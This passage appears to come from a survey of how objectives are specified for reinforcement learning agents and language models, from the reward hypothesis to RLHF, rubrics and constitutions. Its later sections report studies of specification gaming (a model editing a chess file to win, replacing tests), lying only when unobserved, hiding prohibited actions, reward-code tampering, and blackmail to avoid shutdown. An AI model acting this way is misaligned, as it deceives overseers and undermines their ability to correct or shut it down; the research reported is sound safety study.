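| Fish | Pasta | Yes | 6 |
| Pasta | Fish | Yes | 6 |
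| Fish | Fish | No | 8 |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | 4 |

Giving the two acceptable menus different totals doesn't help. If each had a higher total than both unacceptable menus, the acceptable pair would have a higher combined total than the unacceptable pair, but the combined totals are always equal.

The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on history. The owner can give the robot a point at dinner whenever the dish differs from lunch, so the robot earns a point a day for acceptable menus and nothing for the others. Alternatively, the owner can add the lunch dish to the state description. "Dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta" are then different states, so a Markov reward is enough.

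*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that two other ways of writing goals, reward machines and linear temporal logic, can also express a two-state task of this kind. A reward machine tracks the stage a task has reached and bases the reward on it. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always", but it cannot express some tasks that a Markov reward can.

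The owner could also settle for one acceptable menu. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a single chosen policy by giving 1 point for each action the policy prescribes and -1 for any other. But this reward leaves out the other menus the owner would accept. Suppose the robot is rewarded for making fish at lunch and pasta at dinner, and there is no fish until the afternoon. The robot makes pasta for lunch and then earns more by making pasta again, although fish for dinner would have pleased the owner.

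To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. This shows that the example isn't an isolated case, but it doesn't show how often engineers will run into the problem, because people don't choose tasks at random.

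### What a reward requires of preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. They assume a person can compare lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the person always likes the histories it produces at least as much as the other's.

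If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they have a utility function $u$, and a suitable reward follows immediately. After a history $h$, each new step $t$ earns the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. On this reading, the reward hypothesis is true for any preferences that meet the four conditions, but computing the reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

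A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, $A$ and $B$. In terms of utility, it requires:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Adding the step can shrink the differences between futures, but it must shrink them all in the same proportion and can't reverse any of them. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a coin toss decides between $A$ and $B$, the person must not mind which of the two has the step added in front.

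Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a reward and a discount for each step can represent them:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount is then part of what the person wants, and the designer isn't free to choose it just to keep the sums finite.

A taxi passenger can easily violate the fifth condition. Suppose a ten-minute delay lowers the value of a hospital trip from 100 to 90 and of a shopping trip from 10 to 9. The delay must then have a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.

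| Trip | Value on time | Value after the delay, by the formula | Value after the delay, to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Shopping | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cinema | 40 | 36 | 0 |

The passenger gets nothing from reaching the cinema after the film has started, so no Markov reward fits all three trips. The remedy is again to describe each step more fully. If the observations include the time, arriving at 8:00 and arriving at 8:10 are different steps and can have different rewards.

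The preferences of the kitchen robot's owner also violate the condition, because the owner's ranking of the two dinners depends on what was served for lunch. Another of Abel and colleagues' impossible tasks involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' assumptions exclude this task, since both policies produce the same histories. That is reasonable for scoring what happened, but a designer may still care how a taxi would react if a child ran into the road, even if no child ever does.

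Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a closely related result slightly earlier. Their basic extra condition, memorylessness, requires that the past never change which of two futures is better. This condition allows a multiplier above 1, so a step can increase the importance of everything after it. They then add stronger conditions, which lead to simpler rewards.

| Condition added to the original four | How to value a history |
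|---|---|
| None | One number for each complete history |
| Memorylessness | A reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything after it |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | The same, with multipliers from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | The final state's potential minus the starting state's |

Path-obliviousness suits goals where only the result matters, such as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's examples of chess, tennis and freestyle swimming. It doesn't suit diving or gymnastics, where judges score how the athlete performs. A sum of rewards can score a routine if each movement earns its marks independently, but not if a movement is worth less the second time.

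Many obligations are even harder to express because they depend on what happened earlier. For example, whether a taxi should return to a house may depend on whether it promised to. A Markov reward can express that duty only if the state includes the promise, so the designer has to know in advance which past events create obligations.

### Values that resist a common scale

Adding history doesn't solve every problem, because people also have aims that violate the original four conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to the completeness condition. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether people can compare values such as happiness and justice. If two things are incomparable, neither is better and they aren't equal, but a reward has to rank one above the other or score them equally.

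If someone is indifferent between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, a €20 discount on Lisbon should lead them to choose Lisbon. If they can't compare the two cities, the discount may not help them choose. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which is true. Someone who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have talked themselves into preferring it. Adding an "incommensurable" option to a questionnaire would help only if people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference.

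The best reply is that a machine has to do something, and either of two incomparable options is as defensible as the other. This is convincing for choosing a holiday, but less so for choosing between safety and privacy. In the second case, the machine should perhaps tell people that the choice is hard and let them make it, but a single score gives it no way to detect such cases.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan themselves say that the reward hypothesis doesn't deserve the name "dogma". It was meant to organise research on goals, and it led to many of the field's best results. They want designers to know what they give up by writing a reward and to consider other languages for goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea by comparing rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the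 same preferences. Researchers can then ask which preferences any language for goals can express and how easily a machine can learn from it.

Some people can compare safety and time but refuse to trade any safety for time. Their preferences violate continuity, because they don't consider a faster trip worth any added chance of a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if preferences meet the other three conditions and memorylessness, a ranked list of rewards can represent them. The agent compares options on the first reward and uses the next only to break ties.

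A single number can imitate such a two-level ranking when there are only finitely many options. If any two routes with different crash risks differ by at least one in a billion, and no route takes more than an hour longer than another, a crash penalty above 60 billion points always puts safety first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine may fail to learn such a utility function from people's choices, even if those people are fully rational. Two routes almost never have exactly the same risk, so a taxi that follows the ranked list would drive for an extra hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, which few passengers mean when they say that safety comes first.

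### Limits, risk and disagreement

Limits on averages break the independence condition. Suppose a taxi company wants the most profit it can make while keeping average emissions within a limit, and has three kinds of trip:

| Trip | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | On the limit |
| B | $20 | 1 kg over |
| C | $0 | 1 kg under |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss replaces half the trips with C, the mixture with A averages $5 and the mixture with B averages $10, both within the limit. The company now prefers the mixture with B, although independence requires its preference to stay the same.

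Charging the taxi for emissions doesn't solve this. At less than $10 per kilogram, B scores highest and the taxi breaks the limit. At more than $10, C scores highest and the company makes nothing. At exactly $10, all three tie, so the taxi could still always choose B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such aims don't always fit their definition of a goal. A large penalty would work if the company limited each trip separately, but that rule is stricter than the one it wanted.

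Ordinary aversion to risk fits the four conditions. Someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 can have a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. For example, the square root of the amount gives about 7.1 for the certain $50 and 5 on average for the gamble. The reward for each further dollar then depends on how much the agent already has, so the state needs to include the running total.

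Some attitudes to risk don't fit, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 with two choices:

1. A certain $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both. No utility function, and therefore no reward, fits both popular answers.

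Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is different from their goals. Someone might decide on reflection that one of the two answers was a mistake. But if they stand by both, a machine that maximises expected reward will make at least one wrong choice for them.

Transitivity, which seems the safest condition to assume for one person, can fail for a group. Suppose one passenger ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such cycles limit how well any reward can fit pooled comparisons. A model too coarse to distinguish the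 options can't fit the comparisons properly either, and a finer one exposes the cycle. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because each passenger is already consistent.

### Several rewards instead of one

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, respond to Silver and colleagues by proposing that agents keep several rewards separate. One of their arguments concerns weighted sums. Suppose a taxi company can divide its cars between two neighbourhoods in three ways, with these levels of service:

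| Plan | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the north | 10 | 0 |
| Favour the south | 0 | 10 |
| Share | 4 | 4 |

No weighted average makes sharing the best plan. Whatever the weights, sharing scores 4 and at least one other plan scores 5 or more. A company that cares about fairness might still prefer to share.

This is a strong objection to weighted sums but not to single numbers in general. The company could score each plan by its worse-served neighbourhood, which gives sharing 4 points and the others 0. If service builds up over a day, the reward has to depend on the totals so far. Keeping the rewards separate avoids this. It also solves the kitchen robot's problem, because the owner can give the robot one reward for fish and another for pasta, and require at least one point of each per day.

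Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon also reject the reward hypothesis, but they concede that this argument doesn't refute it, because the state can include the animal's hunger and thirst and the reward can weight them accordingly. They think the real difficulty is that a drive may set a minimum to be met instead of a quantity to maximise, which can break independence, as the emissions limit does.

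The practical case for several rewards is more persuasive. When people change their priorities, an agent that has learned about each aim separately can switch quickly. After an accident, investigators can see which trade-off led to it. Vamplew and colleagues also describe a parrot getting loose in a factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could recognise that the trade-off is new and shut down or ask a person.

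An agent with separate rewards still needs a rule for combining them to choose an action, and Vamplew and colleagues expect people to supply and revise that rule. Someone must still decide on the weights, but with separate rewards, people can see the trade-offs and change them without retraining the whole system.

### Are preferences the right starting point?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question an assumption that most of this work shares. They criticise a "preferentist" approach, which combines four ideas:

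- People act roughly to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build AI systems to do the same.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) links the approach to economic theory and cites Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook as one source for its emphasis on expected utility.

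Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Two passengers may both ask a taxi to slow down, one because of carsickness and the other out of concern for cyclists. On a road without cyclists, only the first still wants to go slowly. Expected utility also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so it gives a taxi no reason to refuse a passenger who enjoys frightening cyclists.

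"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes standards that suit a system's role and that everyone with a stake in it has agreed on. An automated taxi, for example, would try to be a good taxi driver, which includes looking after people outside the car. These standards are a better guide to whose interests count than passenger preferences are. An outside authority again sets the objective, as in Russell and Norvig's first edition, but it now needs the agreement of the people affected.

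The main difficulty is turning such a standard into something a machine can learn. "AI Agents and Hard Choices" predicts that preference-based methods will remain important, partly because data on behaviour is plentiful. Someone also has to judge whether a particular ride met the standard, and comparisons between rides may be the easiest judgements to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Their case is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose users have many aims that conflict or change with the situation.

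### Finding a reward that exists

Abel and colleagues' paper includes an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. It lists the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action.
2. It calculates how often each policy visits each state.
3. It looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat the others by the widest margin.

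Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a goal in one square and fire in another. The agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They wanted it to be extremely cautious next to the fire, moving only in safe directions and relying on slips to make progress. With the reward the algorithm produced, a standard learning program quickly found an acceptable policy. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and -1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

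The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. A designer who has both already knows what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the agent is supposed to work out. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. For example, a taxi-driving task might have a suitable reward in each of two cities but no single reward that works in both.

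Bowling and colleagues' conditions greatly reduce how many numbers a designer must specify. With 10 possible observations and 2 actions, there are 20 possible steps and about $10^{26}$ histories of 20 steps. A designer with arbitrary preferences might need a separate number for each history, but one whose preferences meet all five conditions needs only 20 rewards and 20 discounts. This is a good reason to use a Markov reward wherever it fits.

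The designer still has to get those 40 numbers right and make sure the observations include everything that matters. The five conditions don't guarantee that nothing important is left out, since a taxi scored only by minutes meets them all. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that even if the squirrel's behaviour does maximise a single reward for survival, an engineer who knows this still doesn't know how to write a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

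Most documented failures are of this more ordinary kind. A Markov reward could have included a much larger crash penalty in the driving papers and expressed the objective exactly in Booth and colleagues' experiment.

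## Objectives for language models: human ratings, automatic checks and written principles

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives it a great deal of knowledge but no task beyond prediction. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write programs or refuse dangerous requests, and for that they need a way to tell good responses from bad ones.

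In Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter, a single authority supplies the standard, but a company that trains a language model draws on several sources, including people who compare answers, programs that test them, other models that grade them and documents that set out principles. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts rewards by whether people or AI models supply them, and describes reward models in general as proxies for the desired objective.

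### Scores fitted to human comparisons

Few people could say whether an answer deserves 6.3 points or 7.1, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds a reward out of such choices:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer.
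4. They train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

The third step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, into the probability that a rater prefers $A$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to both doesn't change them, just as the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

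The size of the difference between two answers' scores depends on how consistently raters choose one over the other, which is an odd way to measure how much better it is. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. The blunt answer then scores 0.41 points higher, and a language model that simply maximised this score would be blunt with everyone. The difference is the same whether every rater finds the choice close to a toss-up or 60% strongly want bluntness and 40% can't stand it.

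The reward model reflects the judgement of the raters and of the company that chose them and wrote their instructions. Raters can judge only what they see, so they may prefer a wrong answer that sounds right. The reward model must also extrapolate to behaviour that nobody compared. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe such a case at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the language model Claude. They wanted good examples of Claude facing an ethical dilemma while able to act on a computer. Choosing examples by the reward model's score worked worse than discarding those in which Claude misbehaved. They believe the reward model's scores were unreliable for this kind of situation.

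Engineers often subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's answers drift far from those it gave before this training. The penalty limits how far the model can optimize for an imperfect score, much as the designer of the speed-only taxi could stop it from getting any faster while more speed still helped the passenger. Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty.

### Checks that a program can run

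For code and mathematics, developers can often use automatic checks instead of human raters. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. In mathematics, a computer can compare the final answer with a known one, or run a proof checker, which verifies that each step follows from the ones before. These checks are inexpensive and consistent, and a confident tone doesn't affect their results.

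They are only as good as the cases they include. Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises leap years and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2025:

| Program | Passes the tests? | Right about 2100? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the full calendar rule | Yes | Yes |
| Checks only whether 4 divides the year | Yes | No |
| Looks up the year in a list of three answers | Yes | No |

The second program would fail if the tests included 2100, which it would wrongly call a leap year. The third could pass again with one more line in its list. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on choosing rewards for future AI systems, mentions a worse possibility, that the model could get a high score by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

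An automatic check reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the tests. It leaves out whatever they didn't think of or couldn't test, such as whether another programmer could understand the code. A proof checker leaves much less room for error, but somebody has to translate the original question into a formal statement, and a correct proof still gets full marks if the translation is wrong.

### Rubrics and grading models

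No program can test whether advice to a worried parent is good. For tasks like this, a developer can write a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
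| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

If answer 1 also claimed that the medicine prevents measles, it would still score 10. The developer could add a criterion about false claims, but this would help only if the grading model detected them. The rubric's writer chooses the criteria and how many points each is worth, and the grading model determines whether an answer meets them. Either can be wrong even when the total looks precise.

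### Principles written in prose

Anthropic also uses a document called a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The document doesn't itself provide a reward, so engineers need a way to use it in training. Kutasov and colleagues did this by having Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. Claude improved the user's question, drafted an answer, reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match. The engineers then trained a model to imitate the results.

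The final rewrite had the largest effect. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of the test scenarios with it and in 19% without it. People wrote the principles, but much of the training's effect came from Claude's interpretation of them. If Claude misunderstood a principle, the mistake could pass into the next model's training.

A general principle can cover cases that nobody listed. Someone who understands why a mover should respect other people's property doesn't need a separate rule about vases. Some evidence suggests that explaining the reasons for principles helps language models too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on experiments by Chloe Li and colleagues, who trained models on documents discussing the principles before showing them examples of good behaviour. Principles with explanations worked better than rules alone. When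 given only rules, some models reinterpreted them to excuse harmful acts, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Vague advice to behave like an ethical human worked less well than concrete guidance, so a document of principles needs to include some specifics.

### When a language model writes the reward

A language model can also do the trial and error that engineers use to design rewards for robots. Eureka (2023) prompts a language model to write several reward functions as code, trains a simulated robot on each, then prompts the model to improve the best one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a branching record of all the attempts, so the language model can return to an earlier reward or combine parts of several.

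They tested the method on 17 simulated tasks. For seven of these, they compared its rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and with simply using the task's own measure as the reward. These are three of the results, each scored on the task's own measure:

| Task | Own measure as reward | Expert's reward | RF-Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running forward | 0.14 | 6.75 | 7.10 |
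| Human-like robot hand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 14.09 |
| Robot arm at a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The first column supports Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the best reward for a learner can differ from the measure used to judge the learner. The robot rewarded only for forward speed hardly moved.

On a scale where the first column counts as 0 and the expert's reward as 1, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 across the seven tasks. The cabinet task accounts for most of that lead because the expert's reward did badly there. Without it, the average is about 1.3, still above the expert's reward. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported further gains of 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on handling objects, by having the language model save and reuse the parts of a reward that work.

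In RF-Agent, researchers supplied the measure that picks the winning reward, and if they measure only speed, a fast robot that wears out its joints will score well. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RDA, meant to capture more of what people want. In RDA, GPT-5 breaks an instruction in ordinary language into steps, writes candidate rewards, analyzes videos of the trained robots and revises the rewards to correct problems it finds.

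In one task, a human-shaped robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package. RDA's early robot pushed it with its torso, which counted as complete success by the task's own measure. After watching the video, GPT-5 changed the reward so that the robot earned points for pushing only while both hands touched the box. On four tasks with this kind of robot, the average results were:

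| Source of the reward | Task success | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The success column alone would make Eureka look slightly better than RDA. The last column shows how GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated videos of the robots. These ratings are useful, but GPT-4.1 may overlook the same mistakes as GPT-5, and those mistakes wouldn't lower the score. The person giving the instruction also has to mention what matters. If they don't mention that the contents are fragile, GPT-5 has little reason to check whether anything broke.

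Models are taking over other parts of the designer's work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude proposed training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as violating privacy. It improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. The scores came from public benchmarks, so people still decided what counted as an improvement.

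### Rewards drawn from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human ratings hold AI back, because a rater who judges an idea before anyone has tried it can't reward it for being better than it looks. They want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and exercise. The user would state a general goal, and a neural network would choose and combine the relevant measurements, then adjust the combination according to the user's later satisfaction.

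This addresses a weakness of ratings and lets people correct an objective as they learn what it leaves out. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system told to make paperclips could change its reward when people showed concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. But people would still have to notice the problem, and the agent would have to not interfere with their reaction. *Reward Function Design* draws on an earlier reply to Silver and Sutton, which argues that they haven't solved the technical problem of getting an agent to care about what its designers intend. As an extreme example of the danger of rewarding approval, *Reward Function Design* describes an agent that kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback.

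Measurements from the world can also miss the agent's effects on people outside the task. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a news service that recommends whatever readers click on. Editors notice and start writing more sensational headlines. The reward counts clicks but doesn't measure the change in journalism that the service caused.

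Lambert and colleagues propose that developers publish Reward Reports. Each would explain what a system optimises and why, whom it may affect, how the developers test it and how they plan to maintain it. A log at the end would record later changes, since nobody can foresee every side effect. They wrote example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing program and an imaginary self-driving car policy for merging traffic. A report gives people outside the company something specific to object to, though it can't make a reward complete. For a language model, it would have to cover raters' instructions, tests, rubrics and principles, and how much each counts.

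### A measure within the agent's reach

All these methods assume that the agent can't tamper with the measure. Sutton and Barto put reward outside the agent for this reason, but a language model that can run commands on a computer may be able to access the system that produces its score.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told several language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek-R1, a similar model, tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one winning attempt, o1-preview rewrote the file that stored the position, and Stockfish resigned. Older models such as GPT-4o tried to cheat only after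 the researchers hinted that ordinary play wouldn't work.

The fourth edition's imaginary chess program bribed the audience, while o1-preview used the simpler method of editing the file that recorded the game. The 1995 chapter had warned programmers not to let an agent read the simulator's record of the environment, and here the agent could write to it. The experiment shows that a plain instruction to win, which sounds complete to a chess player, left out the assumption that the win must come from legal moves. It doesn't show how often models break a clear rule, because the researchers had left the file within reach and hadn't forbidden changes to it.

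METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that agents breaking the rules of an OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to learn how it scored them. An agent that knows the scoring can tailor its work to the evaluator, and its score is then a weaker guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

Hidden misbehaviour causes a related difficulty. *Reward Function Design* argues that penalising a learner for lying in effect penalises it for getting caught. Suppose a successful lie earns 3 points, a detected one loses 10, and the developers detect 80% of lies. Lying at random then loses 7.4 points per lie on average. But an agent that can recognise the other 20% in advance earns 3 points for each of those lies, so training could teach it to lie only when nobody will notice. The essay predicts that almost every reward in current use would eventually produce scheming agents. This is a theoretical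 argument about future systems, and it depends on how a learner generalises from the lies it gets away with.

It has become harder to rule this out by reading what a model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other systems have also tried to hide actions that their instructions prohibited. Anthropic's researchers are therefore putting more work into examining the network's internal activity, which provides evidence they can't get from the model's answers.

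### Do agents learn to want reward?

It is tempting to say that a model that games its score must want a high score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misunderstands what reward does. In a common family of training methods, called policy gradients, the reward determines how much the network changes after an action. The simplest version is:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

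Here $w$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the return and $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. The gradient $\nabla_w$ gives the direction to change the weights to make the action more likely.

Suppose a robot has a single weight, $w$, and puts rubbish in the bin with probability $1/(1 + e^{-w})$. It starts with $w = 0$, so the probability is 50%. If it uses the bin and earns 1 point, the formula with $\alpha = 1$ raises $w$ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The calculation does not give the robot a desire for points or any information about them.

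A more sophisticated robot might come to want something, but the reward doesn't settle what. If a person presses a reward button whenever rubbish goes in the bin, wanting a tidy room and wanting the button pressed lead to the same behaviour. Only an unusual choice separates them:

| What the robot wants | Rubbish in the bin, no reward | Reward, no rubbish in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| A tidy room | Chooses this | |
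| Reward | | Chooses this |

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably makes the choice in the second row, and expects training to produce mostly agents that are not reward optimizers. A robot that already cares about tidiness would see that pressing its own button might change what it cares about, which gives it a reason not to press it. Many people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for having descendants without making that their main aim.

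Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a tool for shaping behaviour, not as a statement of what they want. Liu and colleagues express the opposite view in passing, writing that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". That is too strong, because Booth and colleagues found that the learning algorithm's settings matter too.

The main reply is that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites the writer Gwern for this objection. One example is a program that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Turner acknowledges that such a program could be a reward maximiser, and added a note in 2023 restricting the essay to methods like the one discussed earlier. Other readers accepted that an agent need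 not come to value reward but saw no proof that it won't.

Turner had also not analysed language models that are pretrained before reinforcement learning. Unlike the robot with the button, which starts with no concept of reward, these models have already been trained on text about reinforcement learning. They may therefore already produce thoughts about getting a high score, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. For this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce it by itself.

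The evidence so far mostly shows models finding unintended ways to complete a task, which they could do without valuing the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It altered the code in fewer than one in 500 trials. This supports Turner's prediction, though an agent could also seek reward without touching the code, and its behaviour might look like ordinary diligence.

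### What training leaves behind

If reward doesn't directly become the model's objective, developers need to know what does. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. The model works for a company and learns from emails that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They considered whether Anthropic's rewards had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was probably a gap in the training. Most of the safety examples were ordinary conversations, and when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

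Two findings support this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was specific to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning on safety tasks also improved its behaviour, whereas faulty rewards should have made it worse. The second finding is only indirect evidence, because the extra training used only some of Anthropic's tasks.

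They then compared ways to close the gap. These are the rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
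| A much smaller set of advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The model learned little from the examples in the second row, even though they all showed the right behaviour. The advice in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas, and led to better results on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

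Li and colleagues show even more clearly that models can draw different lessons from the same examples. They first trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and another on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. They then trained both models to state those preferences. According to The Decoder, the first model then leaned towards pro-American policy positions, and the second favoured accessible art and fashion. In tests, the same kind of preparation reduced the rate at which one model acted harmfully to avoid shutdown from 54% to 7%. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues found that their own improvements did.

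These results are encouraging, but nobody can yet write down a set of values and count on training to instil them. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone on that test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other rewards encourage cheating.

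### Does the 1995 definition still fit?

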